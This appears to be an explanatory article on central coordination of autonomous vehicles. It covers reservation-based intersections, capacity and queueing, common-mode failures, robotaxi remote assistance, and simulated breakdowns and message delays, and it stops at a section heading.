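# Centralized coordination of many autonomous vehicles and how it fails at scale

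## What does central coordination of vehicles mean?

Central coordination of autonomous vehicles means that a controller decides some of the movements of many vehicles. The controller may be a computer at a road junction, the lead vehicle of a convoy or the control centre of a taxi company. The main attraction is capacity, the largest flow of vehicles that a road or junction can sustain. Vehicles that know their neighbours' movements in advance can follow one another more closely and cross one another's paths with less waiting. The drawback is that vehicles depend on the controller. They need another way to proceed when its instructions stop, and a fault in the controller can halt working vehicles.

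*Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles* (Mariani, Cabri and Zambonelli, 2020) defines coordination as the decision making that directs vehicles' actions towards a goal they could not reach as well, or at all, on their own. It requires any coordination scheme to have two properties, safety and liveness. Safety means that something bad never happens, such as a collision in the junction. Liveness means that something good eventually happens, such as every car getting across. A junction where every vehicle waits for ever is safe but lacks liveness. Liveness can fail through starvation, when a vehicle never gets its turn while others go, or through gridlock, when vehicles form a ring in which each is blocked by the next. Schemes are also judged on quality, usually measured at a junction by average delay.

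### Four places where coordination can sit

At the lowest level, each vehicle's computer uses the vehicle's own sensors to stay in its lane, keep its distance from the vehicle ahead and obey traffic lights. Any coordination between vehicles comes from traffic law and from signals designed for human drivers. Adaptive cruise control (ACC), which uses only a vehicle's own sensors to follow the one ahead automatically, is at this level.

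At the next level up, vehicles form a platoon, a line in which they follow one another closely under automatic control. They commonly use cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC), which combines each vehicle's own sensor readings with data radioed from other vehicles. A follower can then begin to brake when a vehicle ahead brakes, without waiting for its sensors to detect a shrinking gap. The leader sets the pace, but each follower controls its own brakes.

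*A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) proposes an intersection manager, a computer at a junction that grants or refuses vehicles permission to cross. An approaching vehicle requests a reservation, which is permission to occupy specific parts of the junction at specific times. Dresner and Stone compare this to booking a hotel room, where the guest gives an arrival time and a length of stay and need not know how the clerk decides. The manager has no authority beyond the junction. Dresner and Stone considered having one computer control a whole city's traffic but rejected the idea, partly because the computer would be "a very sensitive point of failure" and partly because it would take control from vehicles that can manage well alone.

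A fleet operator's control centre has the widest reach of the four and the least control over each car. Its servers assign trips and send out maps and software. Its staff provide remote assistance, which means they answer a driverless vehicle's queries but don't steer it.

These levels differ in how much of the decision they leave to the vehicle, which is also how Mariani and colleagues classify the field. They also differ in whether the vehicles share a goal. Those in a platoon or a single fleet do, but unrelated vehicles at a junction each benefit from going first, which gives some of them an incentive to cheat.

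### What exists in late 2026

The number of commercial robotaxis worldwide more than doubled in 2025, to about 8,000, according to an International Energy Agency figure cited in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026). Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had opened its driverless service in 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). A month later, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) put Waymo's fleet at 4,000 vehicles, with 20,000 planned by the end of 2027.

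An onboard system, not a control centre, does all the real-time driving in Waymo's cars, according to the company's letter of February 17, 2026 (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). When the system meets an ambiguous scene, it sends a request to a pool of remote staff. Someone replies within seconds, and the system may use or reject the advice, though most of the time it has resolved the question before the answer comes. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 people on duty at any moment for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. They work from four sites in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, and if one site goes down, its work passes automatically to the others.

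That is the company's own account, given to a senator who doubted it. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the replies of seven companies, found that all seven use remote staff and that none would disclose how often. Tesla's staff can also take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. The report cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it wrong information, so the onboard system does not reliably filter out bad advice. Even so, robotaxis drive themselves and share software, maps, servers and a pool of staff.

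Reservation intersections, by contrast, are still at the research stage. *Miniature Testbed for Validating Multi-Agent Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports one trial with five small connected cars and another in which a human-driven car joined four of them. It describes intersection management run from the roadside as "evaluated mainly in simulations". *A Practical Implementation of Day-3 Cooperative Intersection with Automated Connected Mini-Cars* (2026) demonstrates a similar signal-free crossing, also with scaled-down vehicles. Theoretical work has moved faster than hardware trials. *LIDSA* (2026), which proposes a different kind of arbiter, lists many variants of the first-come-first-served reservation, some with no central arbiter.

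### Central, tightly coupled, identical

People who worry about "centralized" systems often have one of three properties in mind: central decision-making, tight coupling, or sameness. Central decision-making means that a central authority chooses for the units. A tightly coupled system has so little slack that one part's error reaches others before anything can correct it. Sameness means that the units are alike. A system can have any one of these properties without the other two.

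The vocabulary of coupling comes largely from the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* and earlier work. In a tightly coupled system, steps cannot be delayed or reordered, and there are few substitutes for a part that fails. Perrow gives a dam as an example. A university is loosely coupled, because someone can cover for an absent teacher and a dean can retract a bad decision a week later. On the road, a platoon of trucks from several makers is tightly coupled even if every truck computes its own braking. Air traffic control, by contrast, is centrally directed but has some slack. Perrow notes that it became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were feasible.

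Perrow also explains why the properties so often occur together. Tightly coupled systems need central decisions because events move fast and only people at the top can see the whole system. But when small failures interact unexpectedly, only people close to the trouble can make sense of it, so decisions need to be local. For systems that need both, Perrow found no clear solution except a redesign that gives up efficiency.

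In a common-mode failure, many units fail together because of a shared cause, such as the same software, server or power supply. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), guidance for reviewing digital controls in American reactors, distinguishes this from a cascade, in which one random failure sets off others. Cars queuing behind a stalled car are part of a cascade. If a hundred cars stop in a hundred different streets because one server stops responding, the failure is common-mode, and more distance between the cars would not have prevented it.

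The average number of stuck cars doesn't show whether they fail independently or all at once. In a hypothetical fleet of 4,000 cars, each car has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting stuck in a given hour. If the causes are independent, about four cars get stuck each hour, which a recovery crew can handle. If one shared cause with the same hourly chance stops every car, the average is still four an hour, but most hours pass without trouble, and in about one hour in a thousand all 4,000 cars stop in the road.

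Software is more likely than machinery to fail in many units at once. *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design* (Wyman and Johnson, 1997) points out that mechanical parts with a shared defect tend to fail at different times because their wear and surroundings vary, while identical programs given nearly identical inputs hit the same bug at nearly the same moment. One of its examples is the Space Shuttle, which carried four redundant computers and a fifth running different software as a backup. Minutes before one launch, the four main computers appeared to fail together. The problem was in clock synchronization, and the backup depended on the same clock.

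The standard defence is diversity, meaning a second system different enough that one cause will not disable both. It is expensive because someone must maintain every version, and independent teams working from the same mistaken specification will all build in the mistake. A robotaxi operator also has strong reasons to run one version everywhere, including the ability to correct every car quickly, but a flaw in that version can then reach every car too. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reported in November that federal regulators were examining nearly 2,900 Waymo vehicles over one behaviour, illegally passing stopped school buses, and asking whether the company's software fix had worked.

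### Headway, capacity and fallback

Headway is the time between the fronts of two successive vehicles passing the same point. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so the capacity of one lane, in vehicles an hour, is

capacity = 3,600 / headway in seconds.

A headway of 2 seconds gives 1,800 vehicles an hour, and a headway of 1 second gives 3,600. Teaching material from the University of Idaho applies the formula to a queue moving off at a green light, then multiplies the result by the share of time the light is green. A lane that could pass 1,800 vehicles an hour passes only 720 if its light is green for 40 per cent of the cycle. Reservations are meant to recover part of this lost time, but not all of it, because crossing streams still need the same patch of road.

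Shorter headways leave less time to notice and correct an error. At 30 metres a second (108 km/h), a 2-second headway puts 60 metres between one front bumper and the next, which leaves a 55-metre gap behind a 5-metre car. The follower covers that gap in about 1.8 seconds. Halving the headway doubles capacity but cuts the gap to 25 metres, which the follower covers in about 0.8 seconds.

A system that runs this close needs a fallback, a simpler way of working that it switches to when it loses coordination. A Waymo car that loses contact with its remote staff drives on until it finds a safe place to pull over. Zoox, another robotaxi company, described a similar fallback to Senator Markey and added that it offers riders fewer cars when its remote staff are overstretched. Dresner and Stone set themselves a stricter rule for junctions, under which a lost message may make someone ten seconds late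 but must never cause a crash.

A fallback can meet that rule and still have too little capacity for the traffic. If a lane carrying 3,000 vehicles an hour at 1-second headways reverts to 2-second headways, its capacity drops to 1,800 vehicles an hour. If traffic keeps arriving at the same rate, the queue grows by 20 vehicles a minute. After ten minutes it is 1.4 kilometres long, at 7 metres per stationary car, and may have blocked the junctions behind it even though no one has crashed.

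### Why waiting grows so steeply

Queues become long well before demand, the flow of vehicles that wants to use a road or junction, reaches capacity. For the simplest queue, with one server, the formula in lecture notes by Jain reduces to

mean time in the system = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate),

where the time includes both waiting and service. Take a junction that can serve 60 vehicles a minute, or one a second. With 30 arrivals a minute, a vehicle spends 2 seconds there on average. At 54 arrivals it spends 10 seconds, and at 59.4 it spends 100. The last step adds a tenth to the traffic and multiplies the delay by ten; the average number of vehicles present goes from 9 to 99. At 60 arrivals or more the formula no longer applies, because the queue never settles.

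The model assumes that arrivals are random and independent, service times vary widely (following an exponential distribution), service is first come first served, and the waiting room has no limit (Bestavros 2003). Real junctions break all of these assumptions. Cars arrive in bunches from the last set of lights, several can cross at once, and a street has limited room. The exact waiting times in seconds therefore mean little, but the steep rise in waits near full use still holds. It also applies to a pool of remote assistants, although a pool of 70 people can work closer to its limit than one person can before the waits lengthen.

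### Three loads

Faults, dishonest participants and growing demand can each make a coordination scheme "fail at scale", but the phrase means something different in each case. For faults, the measure is how many vehicles one failure stops. A design scales well if that number stays the same as the fleet grows. In the mass robotaxi stoppages of 2025 and 2026, the number grew with the fleet.

A dishonest participant is a vehicle that sends false data, whether its owner or an intruder is responsible. Dresner and Stone's junction can give priority to emergency vehicles, so a private car posing as an ambulance would save time by delaying others. One such car does little harm, but the system fails at scale when cheating is rewarding enough to spread, or when a single false message displaces many honest vehicles. Encryption gives only partial protection. Waymo encrypts the link between its cars and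 its support systems and has each end verify the other. This establishes who sent a message but not whether it is true, and a hijacked vehicle has valid credentials.

Central coordination can fail because demand grows, even if nothing breaks and no vehicle cheats. It fails in this way when delay rises out of proportion to traffic, or when some vehicles wait far too long while the average delay still looks acceptable. Growing demand also strains the staff who support a fleet. At the February 2026 ratio of remote assistants to cars, Waymo's planned 20,000 cars would need about 470 assistants on duty, though the company expects to need fewer because its cars now send fewer requests per mile. Roads have no similar relief in prospect, and they also face induced travel, the extra travel that appears because travel has become faster, cheaper or easier. This travel may fill the capacity that coordination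 frees. The junction would then be back where a little more traffic adds a lot of delay, with vehicles following each other more closely than before.

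## How does an intersection run by reservations work?

A traffic light gives a junction to one set of movements at a time, including patches of road that those movements never touch. A reservation scheme divides the junction into much smaller patches and assigns each one to a single vehicle for a fraction of a second. Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin simulated a prototype in 2004, and many later designs build on it or react against it. Cars in the prototype could not turn, had to cross at a constant speed and received every other car's position by unspecified means. Their 2005 paper, *Multiagent Traffic Management*, lifted those restrictions and specified the messages that vehicles and the intersection manager exchange. Their 2008 article added human drivers and emergency vehicles.

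### From request to permission

As a car approaches, its software sends the intersection manager a request with 15 fields. Four give the planned arrival time, lane, speed and direction of turn. Nine describe the car, including its length, its width and how quickly it can turn its front wheels. The other two are an identifier and a flag for emergency vehicles.

The manager needs the physical details because it simulates the crossing before it answers. It divides the junction into a grid of tiles, moves a virtual copy of the car along its path in small time steps, and notes which tiles the car would cover at each step. If another vehicle has already reserved one of those tiles for the same time, the attempt fails. In the 2008 version, Dresner and Stone allow at most two attempts per request. In the first, the car accelerates to top speed as it enters, and in the second it keeps its arrival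 speed. A car arriving at under 10 metres a second gets only the first attempt, because a slow crossing occupies tiles for too long. In the prototype, a car that slowed for lack of a reservation then had to cross slowly, which delayed the next car, and in heavy traffic the junction eventually jammed.

If an attempt succeeds, the manager books the tiles and sends a confirmation with the arrival time, how early or late the car may be, and the accelerations it must follow inside the junction. If these terms differ from those in the request, the confirmation is a counter-offer, and it binds the car unless the car cancels it.

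If both attempts fail, the manager sends a refusal, and the car slows down and sends a new request. After a refusal, the manager ignores requests from that car for half a second, or for half the time left until its planned arrival if that is shorter. This keeps distant cars from flooding the manager with messages but lets a car waiting at the line send requests almost continuously.

Much also depends on how well the car predicts its own arrival. Dresner and Stone's cars start out assuming that they will be able to speed up, and switch to assuming their current speed once they have had to give up a reservation. In moderate traffic this cut the average from about 561 messages per car to 6. (The article's table has the two labels the wrong way round, but its text is clear about the direction.)

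The car receives the manager's decision but not the policy behind it, so a city could change the policy without changing the cars. A manager that answers each request with a reservation in the next green period works like a traffic light, and one that refuses every car that has not stopped works like a stop sign.

### A worked example with four tiles

Suppose two roads cross, each with one lane in each direction and traffic on the right. The manager divides the junction into four tiles and time into half-second slots. A car occupies each tile on its path for two slots, and for one of those slots it straddles both tiles.

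Car A, heading north, requests to arrive in slot 1. It needs the south-east tile in slots 1 and 2 and the north-east tile in slots 2 and 3. Both tiles are free in those slots, so the manager confirms the reservation.

Car B, heading west, requests arrival in slot 2. It needs the north-east tile in slots 2 and 3, when A has it, so the manager refuses. B slows down and requests slot 4 instead. It now needs the north-east tile in slots 4 and 5 and the north-west tile in slots 5 and 6, and the manager confirms. B loses one second and does not have to stop.

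Between B's two requests, car C, heading south, asks to arrive in slot 2. Its path crosses only the two western tiles, which are free, so it gets its reservation at once.

| Tile | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Slot 5 | Slot 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South-east | A | A | | | | |
| North-east | | A | A | B | B | |
| North-west | | C | C | | B | B |
| South-west | | | C | C | | |

C crosses before B although B asked first, because a refused car keeps no place in line. The rule is called "first come, first served", but it only sets the order in which the manager considers requests. In their survey of the field, *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management*, Zhong, Nejad and Lee (2020) made the same point and found that most designs used the rule anyway.

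Within a single lane this caused real trouble. Cars further back, expecting to speed up, booked tiles that the car at the front needed, and then could not use them because the front car was in their way. Dresner and Stone's remedy is an estimate of each car's distance from the junction:

distance = arrival speed × time until arrival.

After refusing a car, the manager rejects every request from that lane with a larger estimate than that car's until it grants one from the lane. A car stopped at the line has an estimate of zero, so no car behind it can get a reservation before it does.

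Because real cars also arrive slightly early or late, the manager keeps each tile clear for a short time before and after a booking. With a buffer of one slot, B could not have entered before slot 5. On the tiles where cars leave the junction, the buffer grows to the normal following interval because cars there return to ordinary driving. Inside the junction the buffer stays small, and cars pass so close to one another that their software has to ignore what would look like an imminent collision on an open road.

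### Why a lost message costs only time

Neither the car nor the manager can be sure that its messages arrive, so the protocol has each sender assume the safer outcome. A car assumes that its request was lost, and the manager assumes that its confirmation arrived.

If a request is lost, the car gets no reservation, so it slows down and sends another request. If a confirmation is lost, the manager holds tiles for a car that never received the reservation. The car stays out of the intersection and sends a new request while those tiles briefly sit empty. The earlier reservation cannot block the new request, because the manager checks only for tiles held by other vehicles. Lost messages therefore waste some space in the intersection, but no two cars ever hold permission for the same tile at the same time.

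If the manager instead treated an unanswered confirmation as lost and gave the tiles to a second car, a first car that had received the confirmation would drive into the second car's path. For a similar reason, the manager cannot revoke a reservation. A car has no incentive to acknowledge the revocation, and without an acknowledgement the manager cannot safely reuse the tiles.

Digital signatures let each side detect corrupted messages and treat them as lost. This doesn't help when a car with a valid reservation breaks down halfway across. In Dresner and Stone's crash simulations, one such car could start a pile-up.

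### What the simulations found

Dresner and Stone compared reservations with traffic lights in their prototype, which had one lane in each direction and a speed limit of 25 metres a second (90 km/h). They tested lights with cycles of 10, 30 and 50 seconds against a reservation manager with a grid of four tiles. At the heaviest traffic they tried, about one vehicle a second, all three lights were past their capacity, while reservations added less than a tenth of a second to the average trip. A finer grid did not always help. With two lanes in each direction, nine tiles did worse than four because cars going in opposite directions competed for the middle row.

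The full version had three lanes in each of the four directions, a grid of 24 by 24 tiles, and one car in ten turning. Average delay under first come, first served reached about 0.35 seconds in the heaviest traffic. Dresner and Stone's benchmark was a policy under which every car drove through as if the others did not exist, and reservations were never more than a second slower. The simulated stop sign was about 3 seconds slower than the benchmark in light traffic and got worse as traffic grew.

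These results are very good, but the test conditions were favourable. Traffic in the three-lane test peaked at 2.5 vehicles a second across twelve incoming lanes, or 750 an hour per lane, which is less than half of what a lane can carry at 2-second headways. The traffic lights ran on fixed cycles, and Dresner and Stone cite an adaptive system that cuts delay by about 20 per cent compared with fixed timings. Better lights would narrow the gap but not close it, because they report that reservations cut delay by two orders of magnitude.

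The simulation also covered only a square 250 metres across with one junction in the middle, so no queue from the next junction ever blocked the exits. Cars did not skid or change lanes on the approach. There were no pedestrians or cyclists, although Dresner and Stone suggest that push-button signals could serve them.

Human drivers cannot send requests, so under the pure reservation policy they would face a permanent red light. Dresner and Stone's compromise keeps physical lights for people and lets automated cars go through a red light if their simulated path avoids every tile that a driver with a green light might use. When half the drivers were human, automated cars waited slightly less than human-driven ones, and people did no worse than at an ordinary light.

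The large gains came only when humans made up less than about a tenth of traffic. The manager could then give a green light to one lane at a time and leave most of the junction to automated cars. With 5 per cent human drivers, average delay fell sharply, but in light traffic those drivers waited longer than they would have at a conventional traffic light. Dresner and Stone consider the longer wait justified by the benefit to the other 95 per cent, though the human drivers might disagree.

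### Letting cars through in groups

A first-come, first-served intersection can switch between roads after every car, and each switch takes time. Tachet, Santi and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Street Intersections Using Slot-Based Systems*, calculated how much this reduces capacity. They start with two single-lane roads that cross, with no turning. Let T₁ be the time the junction needs for a vehicle when the next one comes from the same road, and T₂ the time when the next one comes from the other road. T₂ is longer because vehicles on crossing paths must stay a full stopping distance apart, while vehicles in the same lane need only a following distance. In their model, T₂ is 1.47 seconds longer than T₁, whereas a traffic light loses 5 to 8 seconds at each change.

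If vehicles arrive at random and in equal numbers from both roads, half of them precede a vehicle from the other road. The average time per vehicle is then midway between T₁ and T₂, so

capacity, first come first served = 2 / (T₁ + T₂).

Now suppose the manager passes *k* vehicles from one road and then *k* from the other. Each group needs *k* − 1 short intervals and one long one, so

capacity, groups of *k* = *k* / ((*k* − 1)T₁ + T₂) = 1 / (T₁ + (T₂ − T₁)/*k*).

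As *k* grows, the time lost to switching is spread over more vehicles, and capacity approaches 1/T₁, the capacity of a single road with no junction. If T₁ is one second, a round figure that roughly fits the published delays, first come first served can pass about 2,070 vehicles an hour. Groups of five can pass 2,780 and groups of twenty 3,350, and the limit is 3,600. In the real scheme, group size varies with traffic, which makes the full derivation harder, but capacity has the same limit.

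Tachet and colleagues found that batching could approach twice the capacity of a fixed-cycle light, while first come first served beat the light only marginally. On their account, then, most of the extra capacity comes from grouping. Reservations alone mainly reduce delay, as their calculated averages show:

| Vehicles a second | Fixed-cycle light | First come, first served | Batches |
|---|---|---|---|
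| 0.30 | 5.45 s | 1.05 s | 0.95 s |
| 0.40 | 10.13 s | 2.12 s | 1.63 s |
| 0.49 | 99.76 s | 5.06 s | 2.57 s |

The traffic light is almost saturated in the bottom row, so the upper two rows give a fairer comparison. Batching does no harm when there is little traffic because the manager collects requests only for as long as vehicles are already being delayed. When no vehicles are waiting, each batch holds a single car.

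The middle row is about 720 vehicles an hour in each lane, close to the top of Dresner and Stone's range, yet the delay under first come first served is six times theirs. The roads and speeds differ, but the main reason is probably spacing, because Dresner and Stone let crossing cars miss each other narrowly and Tachet and colleagues do not. The 0.35-second figure therefore depends partly on how close a regulator would let two cars pass. *Basic Simulation Environment for Highly Customized Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Kinematic Scenarios* tested slot-based control in a separate simulator and found a bottleneck at 650 to 750 vehicles an hour per lane.

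### Guaranteeing a limit on delay

Simulations can show that a scheme usually works, but not that it always will. In *Polling-systems-based Autonomous Vehicle Coordination in Traffic Intersections with No Traffic Signals*, Miculescu and Karaman (2016) proved that theirs always will by treating the junction as a polling system. In this standard queueing-theory model, one server works through several queues and loses time whenever it changes queue. Each time a car arrives, the controller simulates the polling system forward to find when each car should reach the junction, then recalculates every car's speed to match.

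In one example, letting a car through takes one unit of time, and so does switching roads. The controller lets through two cars from the first road, four from the second, three from the first and one from the second. The ten cars and three switches take 13 units. Switching roads after every car would require nine switches and take 19 units.

Miculescu and Karaman prove that no cars collide and that no car's delay exceeds the wait of the matching customer in the abstract queue. Decades of results on such queues then apply directly to traffic. The proof needs a policy that slots each new arrival into the existing order without reshuffling the rest. It also needs a controlled approach road of at least

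2 × (top speed)² / (maximum acceleration).

At a speed of 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, that distance is 150 metres, which is longer than many city blocks. At 25 metres per second, it is more than 400 metres.

Two further assumptions limit the practical value of the guarantee. The model assumes that a car arriving too late to avoid the one in front does not enter, and Miculescu and Karaman imagine it leaving by a side exit. The model also counts cars as safe as long as they do not overlap, so they can follow bumper to bumper at full speed. A real controller would have to treat every car as longer than it is, which would reduce capacity.

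### Letting the manager set the times

In Dresner and Stone's protocol, the manager evaluates one plan at a time as cars propose them. Levin and Rey (2017) argue in *Conflict-point formulation of intersection control for autonomous vehicles* that this has severely limited the efficiency of reservations. In their protocol, AIM*, the manager assigns the reservations itself and can choose them jointly. AIM* also replaces tiles with conflict points, the places where two possible paths cross, and allows one vehicle at each point at a time.

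The choice becomes a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem that combines yes-or-no decisions, such as which of two cars goes first, with continuous quantities such as entry times. Solving it gives the best schedule, but the number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of cars. Ten cars whose paths all conflict can cross in more than 3.6 million orders. Li, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Intersection Coordination with Priority-Based Search for Autonomous Vehicles*, judge the exact method too slow for real-time use. Their alternative plans a path for each car and looks for a collision between two of them. It then tries making each of the two give way, starting with the more promising option, and repeats the process until no collisions remain. In their tests, this method ran much faster than the exact one and gave schedules almost as good. Its schedules were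 clearly better than those from first come, first served, though it took slightly more computing time.

The manager's calculation speed deserves more attention than it has had. Zhong and colleagues found no study that set a deadline for the manager to respond, although a car travelling at 15 metres a second covers 30 metres during a two-second wait.

### Trials with physical vehicles

Physical tests predate the 2004 prototype. Dresner and Stone describe a 2003 system by Kolodko and Vlacic that admitted one vehicle to the junction at a time. It ran first on robots 30 centimetres across and then on two-seat vehicles with a top speed of 30 km/h. The vehicles decided the order among themselves, without a manager.

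Progress with full-size vehicles since then has been modest. According to *A Practical Implementation of Day-3 Cooperative Intersection with Automated Connected Mini-Cars*, field trials have typically involved two or three vehicles and a single crossing under tightly controlled conditions. Both trials it cites used distributed control, so neither tested a central manager. European standards for the messages between such a manager and cars were still unfinished in 2026.

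The mini-car experiment does have a central controller, which runs on a laptop. Four cars, each half a metre long, drove around a figure-eight track at up to 1 metre a second. An approaching car sends the controller a plan, and the controller sends back the times at which each part of the junction is available. If the plan fits those times, the car has its reservation. Otherwise, it sends a later plan. The exchange settles quickly because the controller can only make the times later. The cars ran for more than an hour, until their batteries ran out, without a collision.

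If a car cannot agree on a plan before the end of the two-metre negotiation zone, or would have to crawl through the junction, all vehicles are supposed to revert to ordinary right-of-way rules. The experimenters did not build this fallback. In their version every car stops, which happened occasionally during long runs, usually because one car's battery had died.

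## What happens at a reservation intersection when a vehicle or a message fails?

A car that breaks down in a reservation intersection can do far more damage than a lost message, because other cars already have permission to drive through the spot where it has stopped. In 2008, Dresner and Stone estimated this damage by simulating breakdowns in heavy traffic, with and without emergency measures.

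### Stopping one car dead

Each trial used a random point inside the intersection, with two imaginary perpendicular lines drawn through it. The first vehicle to cross either line stopped instantly and stayed there. Any vehicle that touched a stopped vehicle also stopped for good. The simulation then ran for another 60 seconds and counted the wrecks.

Dresner and Stone set traffic at 5 vehicles a second at a junction with three lanes in each direction and 10 a second at one with six, or about 1,500 an hour in each incoming lane. They chose this rate, which was close to the most the manager could handle, so that the junction would be full when the car stopped.

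The simulation stopped one vehicle on purpose and tested three responses by the intersection manager. In the worst case, the manager did not react and kept granting reservations. In another version, it stopped granting reservations but sent no warning. In the full version, it stopped granting reservations and broadcast an emergency message, which reached either every vehicle or only some of them. The table gives the average number of vehicles wrecked, including the one stopped on purpose, with margins of error of about ±6 per cent or less.

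| Manager's response | 3 lanes | 6 lanes | 3 lanes, 5% human drivers | 6 lanes, 5% human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 90.9 | 19.3 | 49.3 |
| No new reservations | 2.63 | 3.23 | 2.23 | 2.35 |
| Also a message, 20% receive it | 2.44 | 3.15 | 2.07 | 2.29 |
| 40% receive it | 2.28 | 2.90 | 1.91 | 2.07 |
| 60% receive it | 1.89 | 2.69 | 1.72 | 1.98 |
| 80% receive it | 1.71 | 2.30 | 1.46 | 1.65 |
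| All receive it | 1.36 | 1.77 | 1.22 | 1.50 |

With the full response, three-quarters of breakdowns at the three-lane junction involved no other vehicle. With no response, the six-lane figure is too low, because cars were still colliding when the 60 seconds ended. At the three-lane junction, the count levelled off after about 50 seconds, by which time wrecks had filled the junction.

The runs with human drivers look safer. Dresner and Stone credit the wider margins that the manager leaves for people, and say their simulated humans did not enter the intersection blindly. But those runs also had only a third of the traffic, which may explain part of the difference.

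### Why cars drive into the wreck

A car with a valid reservation drives into a wreck in the junction at its planned speed, because its software ignores apparent collisions there. A manager that doesn't know about the wreck keeps issuing reservations through it, because its records show the blocked tiles as free.

Refusing new reservations prevents most of the collisions, since a car without one must stop at the line. It takes about three seconds to have any effect, because cars that already hold reservations keep coming. The manager therefore also sends an emergency message. Any car that receives it and can still stop before the intersection does so, even if it holds a reservation, and cars already inside start reacting to their sensors again. The manager repeats this message and sends nothing else, because it cannot detect which cars have received it.

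In Dresner and Stone's design, a car inside the junction that receives the message brakes only if it expects a collision. Their first idea was to make every car brake, but they realized that a car about to leave the junction would then stop inside it and become another obstacle. This matters most when the wreck is at the edge, where few cars would have hit it anyway.

The sum of the squared impact speeds is a rough measure of damage, since a car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed. At the six-lane junction, refusing reservations cut this sum by a factor of more than 25, and sending the message halved what was left.

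All these results assume that the manager detects the crash immediately. When Dresner and Stone delayed its reaction by five seconds, about as many cars crashed as when it reacted immediately but no car received the message. For short delays, each second added about as many crashed cars as another 20 per cent of cars missing the message, and the two effects were additive. This is probably because a car keeps driving on its reservation whether the message is late or missed. The message mostly helps cars that arrive in the first few seconds after the crash, so a five-second delay leaves few that it can help. With longer delays, the number of crashed cars approaches the number for a manager that never reacts.

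Fast detection probably requires the car to report its own crash, using a sensor like the one that fires an airbag, because roadside cameras are slower. Cars can also send a message when they leave the junction, so a missing message might indicate a problem. However, the message is optional, and its absence becomes apparent late.

### Would it be safer than today's junctions?

Dresner and Stone think so. They take 3.23 vehicles per accident, the six-lane average when no car receives the message, and assume that an accident today involves only one vehicle, which is deliberately generous to today's roads. Automated accidents would then have to be about 70 per cent rarer to break even. An American federal report blamed driver error for more than 95 per cent of accidents. If automation removed all of those, the number of wrecked vehicles, as a share of today's, would be

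0.05 × 3.23 = 0.16,

which is where their claim of a reduction of "over 80%" comes from.

The same calculation shows how much depends on detection. At 90.9 vehicles per accident, there would be 4.5 times as many wrecks as today. The break-even point is 20 vehicles per accident. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Failure at Intersections of Autonomous Vehicles*, Dresner and Stone (2008) themselves call the system "unsuitable for deployment" without the emergency measures.

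The weakest assumption is that human error disappears and no other errors replace it. Dresner and Stone list software errors among the likely causes of crashes in automated traffic, but they leave them out of their calculation. The robotaxis that illegally passed stopped school buses made such errors. If automation prevented 60 per cent of accidents instead of 95, the result would be 0.4 × 3.23 = 1.29, making the junction more dangerous than today's.

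The simplified crashes could bias the result in either direction. A real car seldom stops instantly in a crash, which gives the car behind more room, but the crashed car may spin or slide into other lanes. The comparison also counts vehicles, not injuries. The finding that refusing reservations cuts the pile-up by a factor of 10 to 28 is therefore more reliable than the estimate of overall safety.

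### When the answer comes late

A late message can be more dangerous than a lost one. Late messages do little harm in Dresner and Stone's protocol, because each car follows a plan it proposed itself. In many later protocols, the intersection manager sets each car's speed instead. If the manager tells a car travelling at 10 metres a second to speed up to 20, and the instruction takes effect a second late, the car will be about 10 metres behind its expected position, possibly in another car's path.

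The simple remedy is to keep extra space clear around every car:

extra buffer = longest round trip for a message × top speed.

*Crossroads+* (Khayatian, Lou and colleagues, 2019), a study from Arizona State University, put the longest round trip at 1.1 seconds for a simulated full-size junction, with 0.9 seconds for the manager's computing and 0.1 seconds for the radio each way. At 22.3 metres a second (50 miles an hour), that gives a buffer of 24.5 metres, or about four car lengths.

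At top speed, this buffer makes each car block any point on its path for 1.1 seconds longer. Added to a 1-second headway, that would cut a lane's capacity from 3,600 vehicles an hour to about 1,700. In the simulator, a manager that used such buffers could handle no more than 0.02 cars per lane per second, or 72 an hour.

Crossroads+ removes the delay buffer by fixing when each instruction takes effect. The car and the manager synchronize their clocks, and the car timestamps its request. The manager schedules the speed change for that time plus the longest round-trip delay, and the car holds its speed until then. The car therefore moves the same way whether the reply takes 0.2 seconds or a full second.

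With the fixed start time, average throughput in the simulator was 36 per cent higher than with the buffered design. With eight model cars at one-tenth scale, the gain was 15 per cent. Throughput in the simulator was also 16 per cent higher than with a request-and-refusal design like Dresner and Stone's, but that figure is doubtful because Khayatian and colleagues gave that design a delay buffer too. Andert (2017) explains in *Crossroads*, the thesis that introduced the fixed start time, that a request-and-refusal design doesn't need a delay buffer.

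The method is safe only if no round trip takes longer than the assumed maximum. Andert measured at most 150 milliseconds with model cars, 135 of them for computing. Two years later, tests at the same university with similar cars measured up to 1.8 seconds, which would require a buffer of ten car lengths. Both figures are the longest delays observed in ten repetitions of a test, so longer ones are possible. The delay also grew with the number of cars making requests at once, so a limit that is safe in light traffic may be too short at rush hour. Better schedules take longer to compute, which adds to the delay.

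Both Crossroads designs therefore have a car brake to a stop before the junction if it gets no answer in time. Coordination can still help when radio trouble is moderate. *Optimization based approach for resilient connected and autonomous* (2022) reports simulations with delayed and dropped messages in which a manager still did substantially better than traffic lights, particularly in light and medium traffic.

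A car can also miss its planned position because the manager's model of the car is wrong or an outside disturbance pushes it off its plan. Khayatian, Mehrabian and Shrivastava point out in *RIM* that these errors, too, require a large buffer. Their manager gives each car an arrival time and speed, and the car works out how to meet them.

### Leaving room for a breakdown

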